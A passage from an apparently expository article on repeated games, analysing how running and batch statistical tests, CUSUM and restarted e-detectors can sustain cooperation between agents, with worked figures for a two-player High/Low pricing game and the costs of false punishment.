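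The smoothing keeps the evidence from getting stuck at zero. Without it, the frequency of Low would be zero after the first High. B's first Low would then multiply the evidence by zero, and no later cheating could raise it again.

While B is honest, the evidence usually shrinks. After 100 rounds with 20 Lows, it is about 0.1. It reaches 40 at round 100 only if B has posted at least 35 Lows. If A read the test only once, at round 100, it could accuse B at 29 Lows with the same 2.5 per cent limit on the risk of a false accusation. Being able to read the test after every round therefore requires six more Lows at round 100.

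The running test's threshold rises with the length of the record, but very slowly. The excess of Lows must reach just under 4 standard deviations after a thousand rounds and about 4.6 after a million. An ordinary test keeps the same threshold throughout, so it eventually flags everyone if it is read after every round.

### How quickly the test detects cheating

Evidence accumulates by multiplication, so it is easier to follow its logarithm, which grows by addition. Suppose B actually posts High with probability 0.6 and Low with probability 0.4, and A knows this and bets accordingly. The natural logarithm of the evidence then grows each round by an average of

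0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of B's actual behaviour from the agreed profile. It is zero if the two are the same and grows as they differ more. It is also the fastest average growth possible for any bet against this B.

A needs the logarithm to reach ln 40, or about 3.69. Dividing by 0.105 gives roughly 35 rounds. If A has to learn B's behaviour, its early forecasts are poor and it loses some growth. By round 50 the expected loss is a little over 1.2 units, which takes about a dozen more rounds to recover, so detection takes about 50 rounds in all. The same approximation gives the following figures for other deviations:

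| B's probability of Low | B's extra payoff per round | Log-evidence per round | Rounds if A knows the deviation | Rounds if A must learn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.028 | about 130 | about 200 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.105 | about 35 | about 50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.61 | 3 | 4 |

The first two rows are rough averages, and a lucky cheat may go undetected for much longer. The last row is exact because a B that always posts Low does not randomise. Halving the deviation, by posting Low with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4, makes detection take about four times as long. B therefore gains more from a smaller deviation. Ignoring discounting, it gains about 6 units before A detects it if it posts Low 30 per cent of the time, but only about 1 if it always posts Low.

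The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so raising the threshold adds relatively few rounds. With 100 agents instead of two, the threshold rises from 40 to 2,000, but the number of rounds only about doubles, from 35 to 73. Cutting γ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds about 22 rounds.

Capitaine and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average detection time for a B that deviates in the same way every round:

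10 ln(1/γ)/ε² + C(1 + |ln w|)/ε⁵.

Here ε is the smallest deviation that the test must catch, measured in this game by the change in the probability of Low. The smallest agreed probability is w, and C is an unspecified constant. If B posts Low with probability 0.4, ε is 0.2 and the first term alone is about 750 rounds. The result proves that the average time A takes to detect such a deviation is finite, but the divergence gives a much better estimate of that time.

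### What the guarantee does not promise

γ limits the chance that an honest agent will ever be accused. The chance that an accused agent is honest also depends on how common cheating is. If nobody ever cheats, every accusation is false, however small γ is. So if the evidence against B reaches 40 and A accuses it, A cannot conclude that B is guilty with probability 1 − γ, or 95 per cent.

The evidence in this test is also a Bayes factor, the number by which new data multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues point out that this is true of evidence averaged over possible deviations when the null hypothesis is a single probability distribution. The plug-in evidence is such an average, with equal weight on every possible rate of Low. If A started with odds of 1 to 100 that B was cheating, and thought a cheat equally likely to use any rate of Low, evidence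 of 40 would raise the odds to 40 to 100. B would then have a 29 per cent chance of being a cheat, and would still more likely be honest.

The guarantee also protects only an agent that draws its actions exactly as agreed. If B always posts High, it helps A and gives up some income, but it isn't following the 0.8 profile, and the evidence against it passes 40 in round 33. The language models in Foster's experiment that nearly always chose the more likely option could trigger an alarm this way without any attempt to cheat. A can avoid punishing such generosity by betting only on rates of Low above 0.2. Too many Highs then lower the evidence, and A accuses B only when B seems to be posting Low too often.

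## How does a running test sustain cooperation?

Capitaine and colleagues attach the running test to grim trigger. Before the first round, the players settle on a cooperative profile, a risk γ of false punishment, and a Nash equilibrium of the stage game to fall back on. Play then goes as follows:

1. Each player draws an action from its part of the profile.
2. Everyone sees all the actions and updates the evidence against each player.
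3. If the evidence against every player is still below N/γ, they all cooperate again in the next round.
4. The first time the evidence against anyone reaches N/γ, all the players switch to the Nash equilibrium and stay there for ever.

For A and B with γ = 0.05, the limit is 40, and the punishment is for both to post Low in every later round. If B is accused, it switches to Low even if it knows that it was honest, because Low is its best reply once A posts Low.

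In some games, the other agents could hold an agent that cheats below its Nash equilibrium payoff, but they would then need a reason to keep punishing it. Capitaine and colleagues leave out such punishments for simplicity. This makes no difference in the High/Low game, where an agent can always secure 0.3 by posting Low.

### Two conditions on the test

The players don't have to use the betting test from the previous section. Any test will do if it meets two conditions.

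The first condition is that the test has at most a γ/N chance of ever accusing a given honest player, which keeps the total risk of false punishment at or below γ. The betting test meets this condition by Ville's inequality.

The second requirement is that the test catch any player who deviates from the profile by at least ε. The average number of rounds this takes must not exceed a single finite limit, which applies to all such deviations. Capitaine and colleagues measure the size of a deviation by total variation distance, the largest change the deviation makes to the probability of any set of actions. In the High/Low game, this is the change in the probability of Low. With ε = 0.2, the test must catch a B that posts Low with probability 0.4 or more, and also one that never posts Low.

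No test can promptly catch deviations of every size, because the smallest ones barely change the actions it observes. But small deviations also gain a player very little. Capitaine and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so moving ε of probability from one action to another raises a player's expected payoff by at most ε a round. In the High/Low game, the gain is only 0.3 for each unit of probability moved to Low. If B posts Low at a rate just under 0.4, it gains slightly less than 0.06 a round.

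### Why a large deviation does not pay

The proof compares what a player gets by cooperating with the most it could get by deviating.

If everyone follows the strategy, the probability that punishment never begins is at least 1 − γ. Payoffs are never negative, so each player gets at least (1 − γ) times the target. For A and B, this lower bound is 0.95 × 0.62, or 0.589. It is based on a falsely punished agent earning nothing, but such an agent still earns 0.3 a round. Including those earnings raises the bound to 0.604.

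Now suppose B makes a large deviation, and the test takes τ rounds on average to catch it. The proof generously assumes that B earns the best payoff in the game until then, and the punishment payoff afterwards. On the scale of a single round, B gets at most

best − β^τ × (best − punishment).

The detection time is random, but the proof can safely use its average. Discounting makes early rounds count for more, so being caught ten rounds early costs B more than being caught ten rounds late saves it. The deviation therefore doesn't pay if

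β^τ ≥ (best − (1 − γ) × target) / (best − punishment).

This is the patience condition for grim trigger, except that the target is slightly lower to allow for false punishment, and β^τ replaces β because a cheating agent can profit for τ rounds instead of one.

A small deviation can still give B up to ε more than the target, while cooperation may give B up to γ less. B might therefore gain as much as ε + γ by deviating, so the result is only an approximate Nash equilibrium.

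### Fifty rounds or 750

With γ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the condition is (1 − 0.589)/0.7, or about 0.587. The minimum β then depends on the detection time. At ε = 0.2, the slowest deviation to detect is B posting Low with probability 0.4, which takes A about 50 rounds by the estimate in the previous section. The upper limit that Capitaine and colleagues proved is much higher. Its first term alone, 10 ln(1/γ)/ε², is about 750 rounds, and its second grows in proportion to 1/ε⁵.

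| Detection time | β must be at least | Highest yearly interest rate, daily rounds | Highest yearly interest rate, weekly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds | 0.989 | about 4,800% | about 74% |
| 750 rounds | 0.9993 | about 30% | about 4% |

The last two columns apply if the agents discount only at the interest rate. A firm that reprices every day meets both requirements at any ordinary interest rate. For a firm that reprices every week, whether the theory predicts cooperation could depend on which figure is used.

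The smaller figure is the better guide. At an earlier step in the proof, the first term is 5 ln(1/γ) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes to about 143 rounds here. Capitaine and colleagues then replace the divergence by ε²/2, a value that it can never fall below, to get a formula that depends only on ε. In this game the replacement multiplies the answer by five. (Their formula also contains ln(1/γ), although the test for two players rejects at 2/γ. Using ln(2/γ) would raise the 750 to about 920.)

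The second term could be far larger than the first. If its unspecified constant C were only 1, it would add more than 8,000 rounds. Its fifth power of ε seems to come from the method of proof, which produces a fourth power that Capitaine and colleagues raise to a fifth to absorb a logarithm. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, report a sequential test whose delay grows only as (1/ε²) ln ln(1/ε) for deviations of size ε.

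They also prove a lower bound on average detection time. If a test accuses an honest player with probability at most α over its whole life, and is certain to catch a given deviation eventually, the bound is ln(1/α) divided by the divergence. With α = 0.025 for each agent, no such test can catch this B in fewer than about 35 rounds on average. A better test could therefore save A at most about 15 of its 50 rounds.

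Even a β of 0.989 is more patience than A and B need, because the condition assumes that a cheat earns 1 in every round. If B posts Low with probability 0.4, it earns only 0.68, and a β of about 0.97 is enough to deter it. If B always posts Low, it earns 0.86, but A catches it in four rounds, so a β of about 0.82 is enough.

Cutting γ to 0.005 to reduce false punishments also has a fairly small effect on the theorem's condition. Detection takes about 22 more rounds, which raises the β in the condition from 0.989 to 0.992.

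### How approximate is the equilibrium?

With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that no deviation it covers gains more than 0.25 a round. This guarantee rules out nothing in the High/Low game, because even a B that always posted Low and was never punished would gain only 0.24.

The steps of the proof give a more useful answer for this game. B gains nothing from large deviations if β is at least 0.989 and detection takes about 50 rounds. Small deviations earn B at most 0.06 more than the target, and the risk of false punishment lowers the value of cooperating by at most 0.016. B therefore gains at most 0.076 by deviating.

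The theorem gives a meaningful guarantee only if the agents choose smaller values of ε and γ. Taking ε = 0.04 and γ = 0.01 limits the gain to 0.05. The first term of the detection bound then rises to about 28,800 rounds, or 79 years of daily prices, and β must be at least 0.99998. The estimate based on the divergence is again much lower, at about 1,800 rounds, with a β of 0.9997.

Capitaine and colleagues set γ equal to ε for simplicity, which gives an equilibrium where nobody gains more than 2ε by deviating. As ε shrinks towards zero, the players' payoffs approach the target and the result approaches the folk theorem for perfect monitoring, but the required discount factor approaches 1.

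### Cheating after a clean record

All of this applies when B picks one mixed strategy and plays it in every round. Capitaine and colleagues call such deviations stationary. They limit their detection bound to stationary deviations because no test is powerful against every possible pattern of behaviour at once.

B has good reason to choose a different pattern. The evidence against B is public, so after each round B can calculate whether another Low would bring the total to 40. B can post Low whenever the total would stay below 40 and High otherwise. A will then never accuse B, however patient either of them is.

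From the first round, this trick earns B an average of about 0.04 a round at β = 0.99, less than the 0.06 that a small stationary deviation can bring. Each extra Low is worth 0.3 to B, but A's test allows only 14 more Lows than expected by round 100 and 21 more by round 200. The strategy therefore remains an approximate Nash equilibrium in this game even if B adapts.

The trick becomes much more profitable if B has been honest for a long time. The test compares B's whole record with the profile, so thousands of honest rounds dilute any recent Lows. Suppose B's record contains exactly 20 per cent Lows, and B then starts to post Low every time:

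| Honest rounds so far | Consecutive Lows needed to reach 40 | B's gain per round if it stops one Low short (β = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 21 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 208 | 0.21 |

The last column shows B's discounted average extra payoff over the rest of the game, starting when it begins to cheat. After stopping, B can go back to posting Low about one round in five, as long as it picks High whenever a Low would bring the evidence to 40.

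After 10,000 honest rounds, B can take almost all of the 0.24 it would gain if A never punished. Meanwhile A earns only 0.06 a round, a fifth of what it would get by punishing. An honest agent would post ten Lows in a row about once in ten million tries, so by the tenth Low A can be practically certain that B is cheating. But the strategy requires A to keep cooperating for almost 200 more rounds.

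This is why Capitaine and colleagues claim only a Nash equilibrium for the running test, not a subgame-perfect one. At β = 0.99, anything B might gain after round 10,000 is worth practically nothing when judged from the first round. But subgame perfection also requires that B can't gain by deviating once round 10,000 arrives, and B can. The agents can't ignore a long clean record as a rare accident, because honest agents produce one at least 95 per cent of the time. More patience reduces B's gain, to only about 0.045 a round for the same 207 Lows at β = 0.999.

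### Starting the test afresh

Statisticians who monitor machines or medical data face the same difficulty, because a process may run normally for years before it changes. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) start a new e-process at every round and add them up. If B begins to cheat in round 10,001, the e-process that starts in that round excludes the earlier honest rounds, which would dilute the evidence. One of their measures of a detector is its average delay in detecting a change after the least favourable earlier data, which is close to what subgame perfection requires.

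Their method, however, guarantees a long average wait before the first false alarm but does not limit the chance that one ever occurs. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) compares the usual criteria and notes that a limit on the chance of a false alarm over the entire stream of data implies the other two, a minimum average wait and a limit on the risk by a fixed date. A and B need the limit over the entire stream because a single false alarm ends their cooperation for good.

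Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show how to combine fresh starts with a lifetime limit. They give each new e-process a fixed weight, smaller for later starts, so that the weights total at most 1. The weighted total is also an e-process, so A can compare it with 40 as before. They address a harder problem, where the observer doesn't know how the process behaved before the change. A and B know the agreed profile, so they can use the simpler form.

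With the weights that Saha and Ramdas suggest, an e-process that starts in round 10,001 has a weight of about one in 1.8 million, so its own evidence must reach about 70 million for A to catch B. Thirteen Lows in a row produce about 87 million, so A catches B after about 13 rounds instead of 208. If B raises its rate of Lows only to 0.4, detection takes about 190 rounds instead of roughly 860.

The delay still grows, but only with the logarithm of the clean record's length. After a million honest rounds, A would need about 17 Lows. Some growth is unavoidable if the agents want to limit the lifetime risk of a false alarm, because they must spread that fixed risk over more and more rounds. Capitaine and colleagues do not use restarted tests like this, and someone would still have to prove what kind of equilibrium these tests support.

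### What the agents must already share

Capitaine and colleagues write that their strategy can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its punishment payoff. But the players must reach those payoffs by randomising independently, with the same probabilities every round, which rules out the best outcomes in many games.

Suppose two contractors can each bid for one job a round. A lone bidder earns 1 and the other contractor earns nothing. If both bid, they earn 0.1 each, and if neither bids, they earn nothing. By taking turns they would average 0.5 each. If they randomise independently with equal probabilities, they average at most 0.28 each, by bidding about 56 per cent of the time, because they often both bid or both stay away. In the High/Low game, independent randomising can reach every feasible average because of the way the payoffs add up.

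A public source of random numbers would solve the contractors' problem and make a statistical test unnecessary. Both contractors could watch the last digit of a published share index, for example, with one bidding when it is even and the other when it is odd. A and B could use two such digits, with A posting Low only when the first digit is 0 or 1, and B only when the second digit is 0 or 1. Each would still post Low 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other, but any other Low would immediately prove a deviation, and ordinary grim trigger would work for every β above 0.54. The agents need a statistical test only if they have no such source, or if each wants to keep its next price secret from the other.

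The larger gap is where the shared profile comes from, since Capitaine and colleagues simply have the players commit to it before play begins. In the two examples that motivate their work, an outside body administers the rules: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for auditors in the United States, and the World Anti-Doping Agency runs the scheme that tracks athletes' blood and other biological markers. Two pricing agents that collude tacitly have no such body, so they would have to arrive separately at the same probabilities, starting round, test and γ.

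If A and B disagree only about γ, an honest player could still receive a low payoff for many rounds. Suppose A uses 0.05 and B uses 0.01, so A punishes when the evidence reaches 40 and B waits until it reaches 200. After a thousand honest rounds, an unlucky run pushes the evidence against B just past 40. A starts posting Low permanently, while B sees no reason to punish and keeps cooperating. If exactly 20 per cent of A's record is Lows, A must post about 70 more in a row before the evidence against it reaches B's threshold. Until then B earns 0.06 a round, and A appears to B to be the one cheating.

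Capitaine and colleagues prove their results mathematically and report no experiments with AI agents or simulated players. Their theorems show that agents that already share a profile and a test could sustain cooperation in this way, but they are not evidence that any agents do.

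## Why does testing in batches deter more but punish the honest in the end?

The running test is slow to catch a player who cheats after a long clean record, because a few new Lows barely change the totals from thousands of honest rounds. Capitaine and colleagues avoid this problem in their second construction by dividing the game into blocks of L rounds and testing each block separately. During a block, the players follow the cooperative profile. When it ends, they add up, for each player, the absolute differences between how often that player took each action and the agreed probabilities. If any player's sum reaches a threshold δ, everyone switches permanently to the stage-game Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, a new block begins and the old record no longer matters. Radner's review strategies also worked in blocks.

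Suppose A and B use blocks of 1,000 rounds and set δ at 0.12. Each extra Low is also a missing High, so it counts twice. An agent therefore fails if its share of Lows differs from 0.2 by 0.06 or more, which means 260 or more Lows, or 140 or fewer. If both agents are honest, the chance that at least one fails a given block is about 6 in a million.

### What a cheat can earn within a block

B can avoid punishment forever by posting exactly 259 Lows in every block, but the 59 extra Lows in 1,000 rounds raise its payoff by only about 0.018 a round.

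The running test also limits B's extra Lows, but the limit grows as the record gets longer, so B can save up the ones it doesn't use. After 10,000 honest rounds, B can post 207 Lows in a row, about 166 more than expected. In the batch construction, B loses any extra Lows it hasn't used by the end of the block.

Batch testing can handle deviations of every kind. A draws its price independently of B's, so B expects 0.86 from any Low and 0.56 from any High, and B's expected total for the block depends only on how many Lows it posts and when. For the running test, Capitaine and colleagues had to show that punishment eventually follows a large deviation, and they could do so only for a B that repeats one mixed strategy. For the batch test, they had the easier task of showing that any sequence of actions that passes earns at most a small amount Δ per round above the target, however B chose the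 sequence.

The timing of B's Lows matters slightly because of discounting. At β = 0.9999, B gains about 0.021 a round if it posts its 259 Lows at the start of each block and then switches to High.

B could also ignore the test and post Low throughout. It would earn 0.86 a round until the end of the block and 0.3 a round from then on. This is the same calculation as for grim trigger, with a block in place of a round, so the threat deters B if β^L is at least 0.43. For a block of 1,000 rounds, β must be at least 0.9992. At the start of a game, four Lows are enough to set off the running test, so it deters this behaviour if β is at least 0.81 (0.82 allowing for false punishment).

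### Subgame perfection after likely histories

Since old blocks don't count, B has the same incentives at the start of every block, however long it has played. Within a block, however, bad luck can give an honest agent a reason to abandon the profile. Suppose B has already posted 255 Lows with 50 rounds to go. If it keeps to the profile, it will reach 260 Lows about 98 per cent of the time. Posting High for the rest of the block would avoid punishment but reduce its payoff by about 3 units. At β = 0.9999, continued cooperation is worth about 3,200 units more than punishment, so B should clearly post High.

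An honest agent gets into this position in only about one block in four or five million. Capitaine and colleagues therefore define a weaker kind of equilibrium that allows for rare exceptions. They call a strategy profile a high-probability subgame-perfect equilibrium, with parameters ε and q, if at every round there is a set of histories such that:

- when everyone follows the strategy, the history so far belongs to the set with probability at least 1 − q;
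- after any history in the set, no player can gain more than ε a round by deviating in any way.

Ordinary subgame perfection covers what happens after somebody cheats, but this definition allows a theorist to leave out histories with obvious cheating because they are very unlikely under honest play. Capitaine and colleagues' proof covers more than their definition requires. It excludes only histories in which the players are still cooperating and the current block already looks unusual. Once punishment has begun, no player gains by abandoning it, as with grim trigger.

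The running test can't satisfy even the weaker definition when ε is small. At round 10,000, nearly every honest history is a clean record, and B can exploit that record to gain about 0.21 a round when β = 0.99.

### Blocks of 1.1 million rounds

Let p be an upper limit on the chance that honest players fail a block. Theorem 4 of Capitaine and colleagues requires that

β^L ≥ (best − target − Δ) / (best − punishment).

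Each player then gets at least

β^L × (1 − p/(1 − β^L)) × target

by cooperating. After all but a fraction q of histories, no deviation gains more than

(1 − β^(2L) + Δ)/β^L + p/(1 − β^L).

The quantity 1 − β^L is the share of a player's total payoff that comes from the current block. A small share helps in the first part of the last formula, because a player can gain little by cheating before the next test. It hurts in the second part, because patient players lose more from a false punishment in the distant future.

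Proposition 3 supplies the missing values for N players with K actions each:

p = q = 2KN × exp(−2Lδ²/K²), and Δ = δ + 3(1 − β^L).

Longer blocks make false punishment much rarer but give a cheat more time before the test. A higher δ also makes false punishment rarer, but it lets more cheating through. Corollary 3 balances these effects by setting

δ = ε/16 and L = (258K²/ε²) × ln(126KN/ε²), rounded up.

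If β^L then lies between 1 − ε/16 and 1 − ε/32, the strategy is a high-probability subgame-perfect equilibrium with q = ε, and each player gets at least 1 − ε times its target.

For A and B with ε = 0.1, a block is about 1.1 million rounds long, β must fall short of 1 by about 3 to 6 billionths, and p is about 3 in a billion. If the agents act once a second, a block takes 13 days, and the permitted values of β correspond to discounting the future by about 9 to 19 per cent a year. At that rate of play, at least 13 million years would pass on average before a false punishment. If the agents act once a day, a single block takes about 3,000 years.

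Halving ε to 0.05 makes the block about 4.5 times as long and requires β to be about nine times closer to 1.

These requirements are far stricter than necessary for the High/Low game. In a block of 1.1 million rounds, B can add only about 3,500 Lows to the expected 223,000 without failing, which is worth about 0.001 a round, a hundredth of what ε allows. The true chance that an honest pair fails a block is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, also much lower than p. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that doesn't take into account that Low is the rarer action.

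However, p applies only to a block that hasn't started. For a block already under way, the proof supports the weaker exp(−Lδ²/K²) instead of exp(−2Lδ²/K²), which raises the limit to about 1.5 in 10,000. The proof of Corollary 3 uses this higher limit for every block, so its conclusion still holds.

### Why honest players end up in punishment

Honest players who follow the batch strategy will eventually punish one another with probability one. Capitaine and colleagues prove this in Proposition 4 for profiles in which every player mixes at least two actions, provided δ is not too large (below 1/2 if each player has two actions).

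The proof uses an extreme event in which an honest B happens to post Low in every round of a block, and so certainly fails. The probability of this is 0.2^L, which for a block of 1.1 million rounds is a decimal point followed by about 781,000 zeros. But the probability is the same in every block and the blocks are independent, so over an endless series of blocks B is certain to fail at some point. Ordinary bad luck will almost always make it fail much sooner.

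This is compatible with Theorem 4 because discounting gives a distant punishment little weight. With blocks of 1,000 rounds, an honest pair cooperates for about 163 million rounds on average before being punished. At β = 0.9999, the eventual punishment lowers each agent's payoff by only about 0.00002.

More patience makes this worse. At one round a second, 163 million rounds take about five years. If the agents discount only at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a punishment five years away matters a great deal, and the value of the arrangement falls from 0.62 to about 0.36, compared with 0.3 for competing from the start. This is why Corollary 3 sets an upper limit on β as well as a lower one. The upper limit is stricter than necessary because of the weaker figure for p, but for any fixed L and δ, agents with a high enough β would lose most of the benefit. Agents must therefore choose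 a block length to suit their patience, whereas the running test works for every β above its threshold.

Proposition 4 also assumes that honest agents never adjust their play to the count. An agent that switched to High whenever it neared 260 Lows could avoid ever failing for too many Lows, but it would no longer be drawing its actions from the profile.

### Could a better test avoid the conflict?

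If β is fixed and punishment is permanent, no test can both limit the lifetime risk of false punishment and stop B from ever exploiting a clean record.

To see why, suppose A will punish B permanently once some test, of any kind, raises an alarm. After some history without an alarm, B starts to post Low every time. It earns 0.86 a round until the alarm and 0.3 afterwards. If this is to gain B no more than ε, with ε below 0.24, the number of rounds τ until the alarm must satisfy

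average of β^τ ≥ (0.24 − ε)/0.56.

For ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.25. At β = 0.99, the condition can hold only if the alarm comes within 207 rounds with probability at least 1/8, because later alarms contribute less than 0.125 to the average. In general, deterrence requires that, after every history, the alarm come within a fixed number of rounds m with at least a fixed probability c.

An honest B might by chance produce the very same actions as a cheating one. Let r be the smallest ratio of an action's agreed probability to its probability under the deviation, counting only actions that the deviation uses. If B always posts Low, r is 0.2, and if it posts Low with probability 0.4, r is 0.5. Over m rounds, honest play is at least r^m times as likely as the deviation to produce any given sequence. Adding up the sequences that set off the alarm gives

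chance of a false alarm within m rounds ≥ c × r^m.

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. The bound may be tiny, but it is above zero and applies again in each new stretch of m rounds. The chance that an honest B gets through k stretches without an alarm is at most (1 − c × r^m)^k, which falls to zero as k grows, so a false alarm is eventually certain.

Requiring deterrence only after likely histories, as high-probability subgame perfection does, barely lowers the chance of a false alarm. If A must deter B after all but a fraction q of histories, the same argument shows that the chance of A ever raising a false alarm is at least 1 − q.

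The argument has three main assumptions. First, the deviation must use only actions that the profile permits, since a forbidden action would expose B at once without any risk to honest players. Second, honest agents must keep drawing from the profile whatever their record. Third, the limits m and c must be the same after every history, however long. A can avoid the conclusion by letting m grow as the game goes on, but this weakens deterrence later.

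### How fast the delay must grow

Quality control involves a similar choice, because an alarm that reacts quickly to every fault will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. Lorden (1971) studied rules for such alarms in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that he required only a long average wait before a false alarm. No rule that meets this requirement has the shortest average delay in detecting a change for every time the change could occur, so Lorden judged each rule by its longest average delay over all times of change and all earlier data.

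By that standard the best rule, when the observer knows how the data behave before and after the change, is a procedure called CUSUM. It multiplies likelihood ratios as Wald's test does, but treats any total below 1 as 1 before the next multiplication:

new evidence = likelihood ratio × max(old evidence, 1).

A clean record therefore does not offset later evidence against B. According to Shin and colleagues, a threshold of 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α rounds before a false alarm.

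A could replace the blocks with CUSUM. With blocks of 1,000 rounds, an honest agent fails the test about once in 326 million rounds. If A instead runs CUSUM with a threshold of 326 million, tuned to detect a B that posts Low with probability 0.4, false alarms are no more frequent. Whatever happened before, A then catches such a B in about 190 rounds on average, and a B that always posts Low in 29. With blocks, catching either usually takes until the end of the block. However, under CUSUM B can post Low just under 29 per cent of the time and almost never set off the alarm, which earns it an extra 0.028 a round, compared with 0.018 under blocks. Honest agents are also still certain to be punished eventually.

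Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, considered the reverse problem of fixing the delay and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This suits A and B better, since their patience determines how much delay they can tolerate.

If the agents use weighted restarts to limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, the delay grows with the logarithm of the clean record's length. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that no method can avoid such growth. Suppose the lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most α. Then for every large t, some change between rounds t and 2t takes an average of at least about

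ln(t/α)/KL

rounds to detect, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old. This is true even if the observer knows both behaviours exactly.

A rough count explains the logarithm. Between rounds t and 2t there are about t/m separate stretches of m rounds. Their false-alarm risks can total only about α, so at least one stretch has a risk of αm/t or less. To raise an alarm in that stretch, A needs evidence of roughly t/(αm). The logarithm of the evidence grows by only KL a round on average, so reaching that level takes about log(t/(αm))/KL rounds.

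Two other papers study monitoring that ends at a fixed time. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on the detection delay, and this bound grows with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. In *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) raise the threshold of a CUSUM test with the logarithm of time, so the observer does not need to know when monitoring will end. They show that this test is close to optimal when the horizon is long and the permitted risk is small.

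For A and B, the detection delay grows logarithmically, which is very slow. With α = 0.025 for each agent, if B starts to post Low after a million honest rounds, the formula gives a delay of about 167 rounds when B posts Low with probability 0.4, and about 11 when it always posts Low. At β = 0.99, A can deter a B that always posts Low as long as it catches B within 84 rounds. The weighted restarts in the previous section would do this until about round 10⁵⁰, with at most a 5 per cent lifetime risk of false punishment.

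The conflict between deterring cheating and sparing honest agents is therefore real in an endless game, but much of the difference between Capitaine and colleagues' two constructions comes from their choice of tests. A restarted test could keep the lifetime guarantee and still deter blatant cheating for as long as any real agents will play. These figures apply only when B switches once to a new mixed strategy and keeps to it, whereas the batch theorem covers every deviation.

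The two constructions compare as follows, with blocks of 1,000 rounds in the last three rows:

| | Running test | Batch test |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds tested | The whole record | The latest block |
| Deviations covered by the theorem | One mixed strategy, repeated every round | All |
| Approximate equilibrium | Nash | Subgame-perfect, except after a fraction q of histories |
| Lifetime chance of false punishment | At most γ | 1 |
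| Suitable discount factors | All above a threshold | A range that depends on the block length |
| Lows in a row before punishment, from the first round | 4 | 1,000 |
| The same after 10,000 honest rounds | 208 | 1,000 |
| The same after a million honest rounds | About 2,300 | 1,000 |

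## What does a false punishment cost, and what reduces the cost?

Capitaine and colleagues propose two strategies, both of which punish forever after the first rejection. If the accused agent was honest, A and B each earn 0.3 a round from then on instead of 0.62, so the accuser loses as much as the accused.

In other settings, a false punishment mostly harms the accused. An honest athlete who fails a doping test loses income and reputation, while rivals may gain. Capitaine and colleagues mention fairness and risk aversion as reasons to prefer the running test, which limits the chance of ever punishing an honest participant.

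False punishment also weakens the incentive to be honest. B keeps to the profile because doing so makes punishment less likely. If the test flags honest agents nearly as often as cheats, B gives up the profits of cheating but barely lowers its risk of punishment.

Whether a breakdown of cooperation is harmful depends on whose welfare counts. When sellers collude to keep prices high, a false alarm gives their customers a period of competitive prices. Anything that reduces the players' losses from false punishment also makes a cartel more durable. The calculations below count only the players' payoffs.

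### The price of a false alarm

Suppose that in each round of cooperation there is a probability p that the test accuses an honest agent. Punishment then lasts T rounds, after which the agents wipe the record clean and cooperate again. Let v be the payoff per round from cooperating and u the payoff during punishment. The value V of the whole arrangement, on the scale of a single round, satisfies

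V = (1 − β)v + β[(1 − p)V + p((1 − β^T)u + β^T V)].

The first term is the present round. After it, the agents either continue as before or go through T rounds of punishment and then return to V. Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − β)v + βp(1 − β^T)u] / [1 − β + βp(1 − β^T)].

With β = 0.99, p = 0.01, v = 0.62 and u = 0.3, permanent punishment gives V = 0.46, so the agents lose half their gain from cooperation because of false alarms. If punishment lasts ten rounds, V is 0.59 and they lose less than a tenth of it.

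The difference grows with patience. As β approaches 1, the value under permanent punishment falls to 0.3, because the agents are sure to end up there. With ten-round punishments it stays at about 0.59, because they spend only pT/(1 + pT), or one eleventh, of their time being punished. (Green and Porter's cartel divides its time between collusion and price wars by the same formula.)

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a round is far higher than the running test allows, because it limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent over the whole game. Agents that forgive can tolerate many more false alarms, so they can use a test that reacts faster.

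### How short can a punishment be?

A shorter punishment is also a weaker threat. Suppose B can earn an extra g per round by cheating, which raises the chance of an alarm in each round from p to q. Cheating doesn't pay if

g ≤ β(q − p)(1 − β^T)(v − u) / [1 − β + βp(1 − β^T)].

False alarms weaken the threat in two ways here. They reduce q − p, the extra risk of punishment from cheating, and they increase the denominator, because cooperation is worth less to an agent that expects to lose it even without cheating.

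To see what length is enough, suppose the agents use a points system, a simplified form of CUSUM. An agent gains 2 points for each Low and loses 1 for each High, but never goes below zero. Either agent triggers punishment by reaching 8 points, and both restart from zero afterwards. An honest agent reaches 8 once in about 254 rounds, so an honest pair has a false alarm about once in 130. At β = 0.99, the shortest punishments that deter B are:

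| B's probability of Low | Average rounds until B reaches 8 points | Shortest punishment that deters B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 105 | about 10 rounds |
| 0.3 | 55 | 8 rounds |
| 0.4 | 23 | 6 rounds |
| 1 | 4 | 4 rounds |

Ten rounds are therefore enough for all but the smallest deviations. An honest pair then earns about 0.60 a round, compared with about 0.48 if the same rule led to permanent punishment.

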